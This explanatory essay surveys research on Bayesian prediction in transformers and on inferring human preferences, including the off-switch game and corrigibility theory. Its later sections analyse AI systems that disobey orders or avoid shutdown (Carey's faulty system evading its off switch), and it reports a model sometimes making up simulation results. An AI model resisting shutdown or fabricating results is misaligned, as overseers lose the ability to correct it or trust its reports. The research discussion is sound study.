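When people's predictions differ from an ideal Bayesian's, psychologists have to work out whether the cause is an unusual prior, an unusual goal or a limit on thinking. These causes are easier to separate in an artificial neural network, because researchers choose its data and goal and know how much computing it can do. A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers called *weights*, which training changes a little at a time to improve the network's predictions. Researchers don't program Bayes' rule into the network. If the data come from a simple artificial process, they can calculate the exact Bayesian answer and compare it with the network's predictions.

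Most of the networks in these experiments are *transformers*, the design used in today's language models. A transformer reads a sequence of *tokens*, which may be words, parts of words or other symbols, and assigns a probability to each possible next token. It processes every token in a fixed number of stages, called *layers*, so it can't spend longer on a hard prediction unless it writes out intermediate steps.

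### Why training favours Bayesian predictions

Suppose you train a network to predict coin tosses, using millions of sequences and minimising log loss. For each sequence, you pick either a fair coin or one that lands heads 80% of the time, with equal chances, and you don't tell the network which. Among the sequences that start with three heads, about 80% come from the biased coin, so the fourth toss is heads about 74% of the time. The network therefore minimises its average loss after three heads by predicting heads with a probability of 0.74, which is also the probability an ideal Bayesian with even prior odds would assign.

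Li and Teng set out the general result. If each training sequence comes from an environment picked at random, then

$$\text{average loss of a predictor} = \text{average loss of the Bayesian mixture} + D$$

where D is the relative entropy between the mixture's probabilities and the predictor's. D is zero only if the two are the same, so anything that reduces the loss brings the network closer to the Bayesian mixture. The prior in this mixture is simply the share of the training data that comes from each environment.

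In practice, a network may be too small to represent the mixture, or training may settle on weights that are good but not the best. Training also has little effect on rare cases. Only about one in two million training sequences starts with twenty tails, so the network's prediction after twenty tails hardly affects its average loss. Li and Teng's analysis gives an upper bound on the error that approximation can add in an environment, and this bound is inversely proportional to the environment's share of the training data. They see this as a reason to add examples of tasks that are rare but important. Even a perfectly trained network would have the wrong prior for a coin that alternates between heads and tails, because its training data never included one.

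### Credences inside a network

A network that predicts like a Bayesian may also keep track of something like credences. Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024), in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*, looked for them using a process with three hidden states, A, B and C. At each step the process stays in its state or moves to another, then produces a token. Each state has a different most likely token but sometimes produces one of the others. An ideal observer, who sees only the tokens, has credences in the three states that sum to 1, so one can plot them as a point in a triangle. The points for all possible token sequences form a fractal.

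Shai and colleagues trained a transformer to predict the tokens and recorded 64 numbers from its last layer for every possible input. They used linear regression to find the two-dimensional view of these numbers that best matched the ideal credences. This view closely resembled the fractal. The pattern emerged gradually during training, and it was still there when they fitted the regression to 20% of the inputs and tested it on the rest. When they shuffled the credences among the inputs, the regression put every point near the centre of the triangle.

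In a second process, two bits are random and the third is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. The first bit doesn't help predict the second, but a predictor needs to remember it to predict the third. Shai and colleagues found that distances between the network's internal states matched distances between the ideal credences (R² = 0.95) much better than they matched distances between the next-token predictions (R² = 0.31). So the network kept information that it would need only for later predictions. These experiments don't show how the network uses that information, since a regression can find a pattern that has no effect on the output.

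### An error that the ideal and a limit predict together

An ideal observer updates its latest credences with each new token. A transformer instead combines all the earlier tokens at once, using components called *attention heads*. Each head gives every earlier token a non-negative weight and adds up the weighted contributions.

In *Constrained Belief Updates Explain Geometric Structures in Transformer Representations* (2025), Piotrowski, Riechers and colleagues adapted Bayesian updating to this design. In their version, each token changes the credences by as much as Bayes' rule would if the network had seen only that token, and the network adds up the changes. Suppose the three-state process stays in the same state 70% of the time and produces that state's most likely token 60% of the time. After two As in a row, the sum gives state A a credence of 0.75, while Bayes' rule gives 0.73. After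 a long run of As, the sum approaches 0.93, but the Bayesian credence never exceeds 0.82.

Piotrowski and colleagues found that the numbers inside their networks just after the attention step closely matched these sums, at least when the tokens were moderately reliable. The next step then adjusted those numbers to approximate the ideal credences.

This theory also predicts when a network with one layer and one attention head will fail. The table shows how much an ideal observer can infer about the current state from a single A as time passes, ignoring all other tokens.

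| Steps since the A | Credence in state A if the process stays put 70% of the time | Credence in state A if the process always moves |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 1 | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.41 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.38 | 0.30 |

With no evidence, the credence would be 0.33. In the middle column, an A is always evidence for state A, but it gradually weakens. In the last column, it is evidence against state A after one step, for it after two and against it after three. A single head can make an old token count for less, but it can't reverse the token's effect, because that would require a negative weight. If x is the chance of moving to each of the other two states, the effect of a token n steps back is proportional to (1 − 3x)ⁿ, which alternates in sign when x is more than one third. Networks with one head should therefore do badly above that value, and a second head should fix this by contributing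 the same tokens with the opposite effect.

Both predictions were correct. When x was 0.5, the one-head network learned a distorted version of the triangle and made worse predictions. With a second head, the network's internal representation closely matched the ideal one, and the two heads' weights combined into the alternating pattern the theory predicts.

I think this is the best evidence that the ideal can teach us about limited learners. The ideal alone predicts no error, and someone who knew only that attention weights can't be negative wouldn't know which data would cause errors. That limit is part of the program, so researchers didn't have to infer it from the network's mistakes, as psychologists often must with people. But Piotrowski and colleagues used the way attention fades with distance in trained networks as a clue when they developed the theory, so it was not a pure prediction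 from first principles. They also can't explain why the theory gets the direction of the network's input numbers wrong for the first two tokens of each sequence. Large language models have many heads and layers, so there is no reason to expect them to make this network's particular mistake.

### Memorising or generalising

Language models can learn a new task from a few examples in their input, without any change to their weights, which is called *in-context learning*. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues studied it in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (2025) by training small transformers on a limited number of tasks. In one experiment, each task was an urn with its own mixture of coloured balls, and the network had to predict the next ball.

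A Bayesian predictor could consider only the urns in the training data (a *memorising* predictor) or every possible urn (a *generalising* predictor). Suppose there were just two training urns, one with 30% red balls and one with 80%, and you draw 100 balls from a new urn, 50 of them red. The memorising predictor assigns almost all its probability to the 30% urn, so it gives the next ball a 0.30 probability of being red, while the generalising predictor gives it 0.50.

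Wurgaft and colleagues found that networks trained on few tasks behaved like the memorising predictor and networks trained on many tasks behaved like the generalising one. Networks trained on an intermediate number of tasks generalised at first, then began to memorise with more training. This is puzzling if training just favours the lowest loss, because memorising gives a lower loss on the training tasks from the start.

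They explain it by treating the two strategies as hypotheses and giving the simpler one a higher prior. Their formula is

$$\log \frac{P(\text{memorising})}{P(\text{generalising})} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}\,\Delta L - \Delta K$$

where N is the amount of training, ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's average loss is, and ΔK measures how much more complex it is. Memorising more urns takes a longer program, so ΔK grows with the number of tasks. Early in training ΔK matters more and the network generalises, but the first term grows until memorising wins. It grows more slowly than N, so the switch comes disproportionately later as tasks are added. For example, if α were 0.5, doubling ΔK would quadruple the training needed before the switch.

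Wurgaft and colleagues fitted the theory's three free parameters to the networks' predictions: α, γ and the strength of the penalty for complexity. The fitted theory closely matched those predictions across 72 sets of conditions, with a mean R² of 0.97 in the regression experiments. It also worked for training conditions that they hadn't used for fitting. As predicted, the switch to memorising came disproportionately later with more tasks, although the last two switches they observed departed from the predicted times. In wider networks, which memorised more, the fitted penalty for complexity was smaller.

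Earlier researchers had called generalising networks non-Bayesian, because memorising is the Bayesian answer for the training tasks. Wurgaft and colleagues reply that whether in-context learning is Bayesian depends on the assumptions. Critics of Bayesian psychology could object that a simplicity prior makes it easy to call a network rational after the fact. "Bayesian" is indeed a weak description by itself, but the particular assumptions Wurgaft and colleagues made led to predictions that could have been wrong. They admit that their settings were unusual in having only two serious strategies, and that the size of a compressed program is a crude guide to what is hard for a transformer.

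### A hundred imaginary patients

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) describes a test that doesn't depend on the choice of prior. Suppose a company has results for the first 50 of 100 patients in a drug trial and uses a language model to predict the rest. If the order of the patients doesn't matter, the model's probability that patient 51 will recover should equal its probability for patient 100, even though it must first simulate patients 51 to 99, because simulated patients provide no new evidence. Statisticians call this the *martingale property*, and any Bayesian who treats the order as irrelevant must satisfy it.

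Falck and colleagues gave sequences, such as 50 coin tosses, to models including GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and had the models continue them. Most models passed over 25 further tosses, though GPT-4 often failed, and failures were more common over 100. Every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test when the data were numbers drawn from a bell curve.

Small errors add up in long continuations. If a model has a 1% chance of going wrong at each step, the chance that it goes wrong at least once is 22% over 25 steps and 63% over 100. Falck and colleagues therefore concentrated on short continuations and removed outliers, which makes the remaining failures harder to dismiss as the result of accumulated errors.

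They concluded that in-context learning in these models isn't Bayesian. More precisely, the models didn't behave like Bayesians who thought the order of the observations was irrelevant. A Bayesian who suspected that the coin's bias was drifting could fail the same test. That suspicion would still be a poor prior for independent tosses, and a company that relied on the model's imaginary patients could reach the wrong decision about its trial. *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) raises the further difficulty that tests of this kind, which use continuous priors, obscure the probabilities a language model gives to its next token.

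### Training a network towards Solomonoff induction

If a network comes to predict like a Bayesian whose prior is its training data, then training it on the output of random computer programs should push it towards Solomonoff induction. In *Learning Universal Predictors*, Grau-Moya, Genewein and colleagues (2024) generated random programs in a language with seven instructions, ran each for up to 1,000 steps, and trained several kinds of network to predict the outputs. They prove that such a network would converge on Solomonoff's predictions if the data and the limits on the programs grew without bound, the network could represent the solution, and training could find it. They call the last two assumptions unrealistic.

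Solomonoff's predictions can't be computed, so a network trained to approximate them can't be checked against them directly. "Learning Universal Predictors" therefore also reports experiments on a simpler family of processes, in which the next bit depends on a varying number of earlier bits and the exact Bayesian predictions can be computed. The largest transformers matched those predictions on sequences of 256 bits, the length they had trained on. On sequences of 1,024 bits the transformers predicted poorly, and LSTMs, an older type of network, did better.

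Larger networks did better on the random programs, and all of them beat a loose benchmark based on the length of the program that generated each sequence. The transformers trained on this data also did slightly better than chance on 15 other tasks, such as arithmetic and reversing strings. This suggests they learned some generally useful patterns, but Grau-Moya and colleagues say they can't guarantee that the networks are close to universal. *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction* (2026) cites Sterkenburg's 2018 finding that no computable approximation can have any of the ideal's optimality properties.

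### Can current language models update correctly?

Filbry, Melo and Gal (2026), in *From Prompts to Posteriors*, first tested whether language models' stated probabilities were consistent with one another. They asked related questions about future events, such as whether a film would score at least 95% on a review site. When they asked each question in a separate conversation, more than half of the 30 sets of answers were open to a Dutch book in almost every case. When they asked the questions in one conversation, 10% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's sets and only one of Gemma 4 31B's were open to a Dutch book. The models seem able to apply the rules of probability to numbers already in the conversation, but they have no fixed set of credences shared across conversations.

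Filbry and colleagues then invented worlds with eight classes of protein and six possible experiments. They gave each model the prior and the exact probability of every result, so it had everything it needed to apply Bayes' rule. When models had to answer at once, the average probability they gave to the correct class was, by the end, at least 30 percentage points below that of an ideal Bayesian choosing its own experiments. Models from 2026 that could write out their reasoning first produced almost exact posteriors, and the best of them matched the ideal Bayesian's results.

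In a harder version, no formula gives the answer, so one has to estimate it by simulation. Gemini 2.5 Pro recognised this, but when it couldn't run a simulation, it sometimes made up the results. When given a programming tool, it wrote a working simulation and matched the ideal again.

Here, extra computation improved the answers, as one would expect if the fixed number of layers had been a main obstacle. But a model that writes out Bayes' rule is applying a method it learned from text that people wrote, so its success doesn't show that the learning inside the network is Bayesian.

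### Learning from an ideal teacher

Researchers can also train a language model to imitate a Bayesian. *Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Qiu, Sha and colleagues, 2025) used a flight recommendation task. In each of five rounds, an assistant recommends one of three flights to a simulated traveller, then learns which one the traveller wanted. There were 624 possible travellers, each with fixed preferences about things like price and duration, so an exact Bayesian assistant was easy to build. According to Google Research's *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians*, models without special training often relied on rules of thumb, such as assuming that everyone wants the cheapest option.

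Qiu and colleagues trained some copies of each model on the flights travellers actually preferred, and others on the Bayesian assistant's recommendations, including its mistakes. The table shows the percentage of correct recommendations after the first and fifth rounds.

| Model | No special training | Trained on the right answers | Trained on the Bayesian's guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 → 37 | 50 → 61 | 57 → 76 |
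| Llama 3 8B | 36 → 38 | 48 → 62 | 57 → 75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 → 37 | 43 → 53 | 55 → 68 |

The Bayesian assistant went from 58% to 81%, and human volunteers went from 39% to 47%. Training on the Bayesian assistant's guesses works better than training on right answers, even though the guesses are sometimes wrong. In the first round, nobody can work out the right answer from the evidence, so a model trained on right answers learns from outcomes that look random. With unlimited data, these outcomes would average out and should lead to much the same recommendations. The Bayesian assistant's guesses already reflect this averaging, which helps when there are only ten conversations for each traveller.

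The models were trained only on flight recommendations, but the training also improved their recommendations of hotels and of real products in an online shop. The shopping task is too complicated for a full Bayesian assistant, but training models to imitate one on the simpler flight task still improved their performance at shopping. All three tasks, though, involve learning what one person likes from that person's choices.

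Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) looked inside these models in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. The version of Gemma trained on the Bayesian's guesses agreed with the ideal assistant's recommendation 84% of the time, compared with 69% for the version trained on right answers. Approximate credences about the traveller could be read from both versions' internal numbers, but the credences from the Bayesian-trained version were more accurate. Changing that version's numbers changed its recommendations, so it was using them to some extent.

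When Tsvilodub and colleagues copied the Bayesian-trained version's more accurate credences into the other version, the other version's recommendations improved but remained worse. It was evidently worse at both forming credences and using them. So a regression like the one Shai and colleagues used can find accurate credences in a network that uses them poorly.

### From small tasks to open-ended ones

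In nearly all these experiments, the researchers chose a short list of possibilities and generated the data with a known process. The networks' success may therefore depend on the list leaving out few relevant possibilities. In Filbry and colleagues' protein worlds, the models were given the eight classes in advance, whereas a biologist may have to think of a class that nobody has described.

They also tried a more open task, a game of 20 Questions in which the hidden animal could be any animal. This task has no correct posterior, so they compared the model's answers with a posterior calculated from its own judgements of how likely each answer was for each animal. When it could reason first, Gemma 4 31B was mostly consistent with its own judgements for up to ten questions. But a model that wrongly judged that penguins can fly would still pass this test if it did so consistently.

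Models also do less well when they have to keep updating during a game against other players. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) scores how closely changes in a model's beliefs follow Bayes' rule. The score for beliefs read from inside the models fell to less than half its starting value by the tenth round of simple games, and by the third turn of more complex ones, such as a form of poker. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (2026), models responded to arguments from a prosecution or a defence, and the large models' beliefs correlated only moderately with Bayesian posteriors. Telling the models to follow Bayes' rule didn't remove the differences.

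Piotrowski and colleagues' method is also hard to apply to a language model. To predict that one attention head would fail, they needed the exact probabilities of moving between the hidden process's three states. Nobody has such an exact description of the process that produced internet text, so nobody can calculate which errors an ideal predictor with a language model's limits would make on that text.

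## Inferring human preferences: what the theorems show

In the flight experiments, the simulated travellers always revealed which flight they wanted. A real traveller may book a 6 a.m. flight to save £10 and later regret it. An assistant that learns from such bookings has to work out whether people like early flights, care a lot about £10 or made a mistake. It will repeat their mistakes if it assumes that every booking reflects what they want, and overrule choices they meant to make if it is too quick to assume mistakes.

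AI safety researchers study this problem because an AI system that misjudges what people want can do more damage as it becomes more capable. They often idealise the problem in their theorems, where the observer may have unlimited computing power and know everything a person would ever do, and the person may calculate perfectly apart from some random errors. Ngo said that his criticism of near-ideal models also applied to this research.

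### A formula for mistakes

Reinforcement learning starts with a *reward function*, a numerical representation of what an agent is after, and looks for behaviour that earns a lot of reward. *Inverse reinforcement learning* starts with the behaviour and works back to the reward function. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, explain that any such method has to assume something about how the one leads to the other. The simplest assumption is that people always choose the best option. A more common one is that they are *Boltzmann-rational*, which means that they choose option a with probability

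$$P(a) = \frac{e^{\beta Q(a)}}{\sum_b e^{\beta Q(b)}}$$

Here Q(a) is the total reward a person can expect if they take option a and choose perfectly from then on, and the sum covers all the options. The number β measures how reliably they choose better options. Someone with a β of 0 chooses at random, and someone with a very large β almost always chooses the best option.

If your β is 1 and cake is worth one unit more to you than salad, you will choose cake 73% of the time. If it is worth two units more, you will choose it 88% of the time, and if it is worth five units more, 99.3%. So larger mistakes are rarer than smaller ones. An observer can also use the formula in reverse. If you choose cake nine times in ten, then β times the difference in value must be ln 9, or about 2.2.

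A Boltzmann-rational chess player would know exactly how good every legal move was, then pick one partly at random, but a real player may go wrong because she never looked at the best move. Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026) use the Boltzmann model in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, but admit that it doesn't capture bounded rationality, because a perfectly Boltzmann-rational person would need perfect estimates of the rewards.

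### Christiano's easy problem

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano considers it promising to build systems that watch what users do, infer what they want and help them get it. But he thinks this plan relies on the optimistic assumption that one can treat a person as an imperfect rational agent and extract the values they are imperfectly pursuing.

Christiano isolates this assumption with what he calls the *easy goal inference problem*. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what a person wants, given unlimited computing power and a complete table of what that person would do after any possible sequence of observations. He thinks this problem is wide open, and that it would still be hard if the person lived in a toy universe and made only simple decisions.

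Nobody could build this table, just as nobody could build Blockhead. Christiano assumes we have it, along with the computing power, so that any remaining difficulty can't be due to too little data or slow computers.

Christiano thinks the difficulty comes from the model of mistakes, which he calls "the main affair". The table already predicts the person perfectly, so a more accurate model of behaviour wouldn't help. An assistant that acted on these predictions would copy the person, mistakes included. To do better, it needs to know which parts of the behaviour to throw out. The usual training method rewards accurate predictions, which doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. Asking what the human brain is optimising doesn't help either, because the most likely principled answer is something like reproductive success.

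Christiano accepts that inverse reinforcement learning works in narrow areas, such as driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that it would work for designing a city or running a company.

### Any reward fits any behaviour

In *Impossibility of deducing preferences and rationality from human policy*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) proved that the easy problem has no solution for an observer who assumes nothing about how people make mistakes. They model a person as a reward function and a *planner*, which turns rewards into behaviour and includes all the person's biases and errors. The observer has to infer both from behaviour alone.

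Suppose someone chooses cake over salad. At least three explanations fit.

| Explanation | Reward for cake | Reward for salad | How the planner chooses | What a helper should serve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational cake-lover | 1 | −1 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Cake |
| Anti-rational cake-hater | −1 | 1 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Salad |
| Indifferent planner | 0 | 0 | Takes cake whatever the rewards are | Either |

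The indifferent planner is enough to prove the first result. For any behaviour, we can define a planner that ignores its reward function and always produces that behaviour. This planner fits everything the person does, whichever reward function we pair it with, so we can't rule out any reward function from the behaviour alone.

Watching the person in more situations doesn't help, because the proof already allows the observer to know what they would do in all of them. Asking them doesn't help either, since answering a question is also behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine someone at a spelling bee who gets a letter wrong, curses, blushes and calls themselves an idiot. Most of us would conclude that they wanted to spell the word correctly, but a planner that produces curses and blushes whatever the person wants would fit the behaviour just as well.

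The second result concerns *regret*, which here means how much less reward a helper's plan earns than the best possible plan. R is the reward function with the largest gap between the best possible result, B, and the worst, W. The helper's plan achieves some result V between them.

- If the person wants R, the helper's regret is B − V.
- If the person wants the exact opposite, −R, the best possible result is −W and the helper achieves −V, so the regret is V − W.

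If B and W are the highest and lowest expected rewards that any plan can get under R, then a plan's regrets under R and −R add up to B − W. This is the largest regret that any plan could have under any reward function, so at least one of the two regrets must be at least half of it. Both R and −R fit the person's behaviour, so the helper can't rule out either.

In the cake example, the largest possible regret is 2. A helper who serves cake has a regret of 0 if the person loves cake and 2 if they hate it. For a helper who serves salad, these values are reversed. Tossing a coin gives an expected regret of 1 in both cases. So the helper minimizes its worst-case expected regret by tossing a coin and ignoring the person's choice.

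### Why simplicity doesn't help

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Mindermann and Armstrong show that preferring simple explanations, as Solomonoff induction does, doesn't rule out explanations that seem absurd, such as the anti-rational cake-hater. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest program that describes both the planner and the reward function.

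If a planner and a reward function fit a person, running the planner on the reward function produces the person's behaviour. So no explanation that fits can be much shorter than the shortest program for that behaviour. The indifferent planner comes very close to this minimum, since it consists of that program and an instruction to ignore the rewards. A rational planner can come just as close if the reward function gives 1 for whatever the person actually does and 0 for everything else. Under this explanation the person never makes a mistake, because they want to do exactly what they do. Negating both the planner and the reward function gives an anti-rational explanation that is hardly any longer.

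The same trick works on the sensible explanation, whatever it is. Adding two minus signs gives an explanation with the opposite reward function, roughly the same length and identical predictions. If the signs add ten bits, the prior makes the sensible explanation about 1,000 times as probable as its opposite. But the signs could just as well take fewer bits in another programming language, and further observation would never change the odds. As with Solomonoff's prior, one can design a language that gives any answer, so the result is restricted to languages in which simple operations such as changing a sign take little code. *Occam's razor* also explores how to extend the result to measures of complexity that count computing time.

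Mindermann and Armstrong conjecture that the sensible explanation is probably much more complex than the absurd ones. If describing a person's biases takes 1,000 extra bits, the sensible explanation's prior probability is lower by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰⁰. One reason for the conjecture is that a sensible explanation has to specify details such as why irrelevant numbers influence what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Another is that people disagree about what counts as a mistake. In a 1974 experiment by Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky, participants disagreed about what was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument for the other side.

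The conjecture may be wrong. The shortest description of a chess program's behaviour is often that it searches for a win, and the shortest program for a person's behaviour might similarly contain that person's goals and biases. The sensible explanation would then be about as short as the absurd ones. But the proofs show that it could never be much shorter, so simplicity alone still wouldn't identify it.

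### Which wrong models do no harm

Real observers make assumptions about how people err, and these assumptions are always wrong in some respects. Skalse and Abate (2023), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, worked out which errors in the assumptions matter. They imagine an observer who has unlimited data and looks for the reward function that would produce those data under the assumed model. They ask whether the inferred reward function has the same best behaviour as the true one, and whether it also ranks all other behaviours in the same order.

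| Assumption about people | Errors that don't change what is best | Errors that don't change the full ranking |
|---|---|---|
| They always choose the best option | None | None, and the ranking may be wrong even if the assumption is right |
| They are Boltzmann-rational | Any, if every option has some chance and the best ones are the likeliest | A wrong value of β |
| They maximise reward plus a bonus for varied behaviour | Some, but with no simple description | A wrong size of bonus |

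If you choose cake nine times and salad once, an observer who thinks people always choose the best option must conclude that you like cake and salad equally. The Boltzmann formula allows that the salad may have been a mistake. An observer who assumes a β of 1 concludes that cake is worth 2.2 units more to you than salad, while one who assumes a β of 2 concludes that it is worth 1.1 units more. The two observers disagree about the scale but would rank all the options the same way.

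Other kinds of error can lead the Boltzmann observer to identify the best option but rank the rest incorrectly. Suppose you like cake best, soup almost as much and salad least, but the salad is at the front of the counter. You choose cake half the time, salad 30% of the time and soup 20%. The observer correctly ranks cake first but puts salad ahead of soup. If you are trying to lose weight and give in to cake on most days, the observer may be wrong even about the best option, because the option you choose most often isn't the best by your own standards. The model can still identify the best option despite a wide range of careless mistakes, but it fails when a bias is strong enough to make a worse option the most likely choice.

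The observer also has to be right about how much people value future rewards. Suppose you count tomorrow's rewards at half their value, so you take a cake worth 10 now over a run worth 15 tomorrow. An observer who thinks you count tomorrow's rewards at 90% will conclude that the run is worth less than 11.1. An assistant that relies on this conclusion and plans for you at a rate of 90% will choose the cake, even though the run is actually worth 13.5 at that rate. Skalse and Abate prove that almost any natural model of behaviour has this problem when the observer is wrong about the rate, and also when the observer is wrong about what people's actions lead to. They call the finding about the rate quite surprising, since researchers often choose the rate somewhat arbitrarily.

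In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a slightly wrong discount rate would still give a reward function with similar best behaviour. In their longer 2024 paper, they measured how far apart two reward functions are instead of asking only whether they agree, and found that even mild errors about the discount rate or the effects of actions can lead to very large errors in the inferred rewards. They also found that when the model is right, the remaining ambiguity does no harm as long as the assistant works in the environment where it learned, but the same reward function is not guaranteed to work in a new one.

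### Someone who is still learning

All these results assume that a person's way of choosing stays the same. But someone who has just started using a film service may not yet know that they like thrillers. Abdel Sadek and colleagues study an observer who has to infer such a person's preferences from their choices, without seeing how much they enjoyed each one.

The first result assumes only that the person is a *no-regret learner*, meaning that the average reward they lose compared with always choosing the best option shrinks towards zero. The observer can then find the best option by guessing whatever the person chose last. From the second round on, the observer loses exactly what the person lost one round earlier. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the first guess adds at most 1 to the total loss. So if the person loses at most 100 units over 10,000 choices, the observer loses at most 101,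 or about 0.01 per choice. If the best option depends on the situation, the observer can copy the person's last choice in each situation and get a similar guarantee.

But the observer can't learn the full reward function this way. Suppose someone orders cake every day from the start. Cake might be worth 1 to them and salad 0, or both might be worth 0.5. They have no regret in either case. However many days the observer watches, a guess of 0.75 for cake and 0.25 for salad is wrong by 0.25 about each dish, and any other guess is further off in at least one of the two cases.

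Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that if a person's choices become Boltzmann-rational as they learn, an observer can recover all the rewards, up to a constant, from how often the person chooses each option. The observer has to know β, and the person has to keep choosing every option occasionally. So people who continue to make small mistakes reveal more about what they want than people who quickly settle on the best option. Similar guarantees for some other measures of error are still conjectures.

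An observer that copies someone's last choice does no better than that person, which is Christiano's point about prediction. To help people who have settled on the wrong option, an assistant would need some other way to recognise that the option is wrong.

### The off switch

People can also correct an AI system by switching it off, but a system that is sure of its goal may have a reason to prevent this, since it can't achieve the goal once it is off. In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) asked whether uncertainty about what people want could remove that reason. In the game, a robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait. If it waits, a person who knows what the action is worth either allows it or switches the robot off.

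Suppose the robot assigns a probability of 0.6 to the action being worth 10 to the person and 0.4 to it being worth −10. If it acts at once, the expected value is 6 − 4 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits for the person to decide, and the person never makes mistakes, the action happens only when it is good, so the expected value is 6. Waiting is better because the person's decision carries information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare this with the standard decision-theory result that free information never has a negative expected value.

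Now suppose the person makes the wrong decision with probability e. The robot gains 10 only if the action is good and the person allows it, and loses 10 if the action is bad and the person allows it by mistake. The expected value of waiting is

$$0.6 \times 10 \times (1-e) - 0.4 \times 10 \times e = 6 - 10e$$

This is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4. The more confident the robot is, the fewer mistakes it can tolerate.

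| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect person | Waiting is better if the person errs less than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 2 | 6 | 40% of the time |
| 0.90 | 8 | 9 | 10% of the time |
| 0.99 | 9.8 | 9.9 | 1% of the time |
| 1 | 10 | 10 | Never |

In this example the robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that not waiting can be right. A car driving a toddler to preschool, for instance, shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

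They also consider a Boltzmann-rational person and a robot whose beliefs about the action's value follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ². They prove that

$$\text{gain from waiting} = \sigma^2 s - |\mu|\,c$$

where s measures how strongly the person's permission depends on the value of the action, and c is the chance that the person overrules the robot's best guess. If the switch worked at random, like a lightning strike, s would be zero and the robot would never gain by waiting.

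A designer who tries to make the robot safer by making it less confident than the evidence warrants also makes it less useful. Suppose the evidence supports a probability of 0.99 that the action is good, but the designer sets the robot's probability to 0.6. The robot will then wait for the decision of a person who errs 10% of the time, and the expected value falls from 9.8 to 8.9. Another limitation is that the person is the robot's only source of information in this game. A robot with other sources might disable the switch, find out what the action is worth, and then decide.

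Later researchers have modified the game. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) starts it with a random draw that determines what the action is worth. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) adds bounded rationality, and *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) adapts a version in which the players can't observe everything.

### Robots with the wrong model

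In the off-switch game, the robot's uncertainty is given. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied a robot that learns what a person wants from a series of orders, which it can obey or ignore. They prove that an ideal Bayesian robot with a correct model does at least as well on average as one that obeys every order, and does better unless the person always gives the best order. As it learns, it disobeys more of the bad orders, until it follows only the good ones.

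The ideal Bayesian robot needs a lot of computation, so Milli and colleagues also consider a simpler one that ignores its prior and adopts whichever reward function makes the orders most likely. The simpler robot has an advantage when the model is wrong. They prove that an error about β never changes what it does, as long as people really are Boltzmann-rational. The same error can change what the Bayesian robot does. Suppose the Bayesian robot starts with a 90% credence that you prefer salad by one unit and a 10% credence that you prefer cake by one unit, and you order cake. If it assumes your β is 1, the order multiplies the odds on cake by only 2.7, so its credence in cake rises to 23% and it brings you salad. If it assumes your β is 3, the order multiplies the odds by 20, so its credence rises to 69% and it brings you cake. The simpler robot brings you cake in both cases, because you are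 more likely to order cake if you prefer it, whatever your β is.

Neither robot is safe if its model leaves out something the person cares about. Suppose a robot assumes that you care only about price, but doesn't know whether you prefer low prices or high ones. You order the £10 dish because the £5 and £15 dishes contain nuts. Someone who preferred low prices would order the £5 dish, and someone who preferred high prices would order the £15 dish, so the robot concludes that your order was a mistake. In simulations, robots whose models left out something people cared about sometimes did worse than robots that always obeyed. Robots whose models included irrelevant factors erred towards obedience but still did better than robots that always obeyed.

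Milli and colleagues suggest a way to test whether a robot's model of a person's preferences leaves something out. The robot that uses less computation should nearly always agree with the first order a person gives. They therefore have it obey ten orders and check, for each one, whether it would have agreed if that order had come first. If it would often have disagreed, its model is probably missing something, and it keeps obeying. In their simulations, when the model was missing something, this worked better than trusting the model, and when nothing was missing, it worked equally well.

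Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives an example in which a programmer's mistake makes an AI system ignore instructions. The system can choose a safe action worth 1 to a person, or a risky action that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50. The person knows the risky action's value and can give the system instructions. But in 10% of cases, the programmer has made a sign error that causes the system to treat the −50 as +54. The system is still uncertain which of the two values applies, but it rates both above 1, so it takes the risky action whatever the person says. This leads to the −50 outcome in 5% of cases, an average loss of 2.5. Since the system can never gain the person more than 2, the person would do better without it.

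An off switch doesn't solve the problem, because the faulty system assigns a value of either 2 or 54 to continuing and 0 to shutting down. If the programmer forces the system to obey the switch, the expected value rises to 0.9. But if the system can also avoid the part of the task where the switch works, the faulty version will do so, and the expected value is negative again. Giving the system a large reward for shutting down makes it shut down even when it is working properly.

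Carey doesn't dispute the off-switch theorem, which assumes that the robot's prior and its set of possible reward functions are correct. To meet that assumption, a system would have to be uncertain about everything that could matter, and Bayesian reasoning over all possible worlds and values is intractable. Real systems will use approximations, and people want an off switch for when something else has gone wrong. Carey would prefer a small shutdown module that engineers can check separately and that works even if the rest of the system is faulty.

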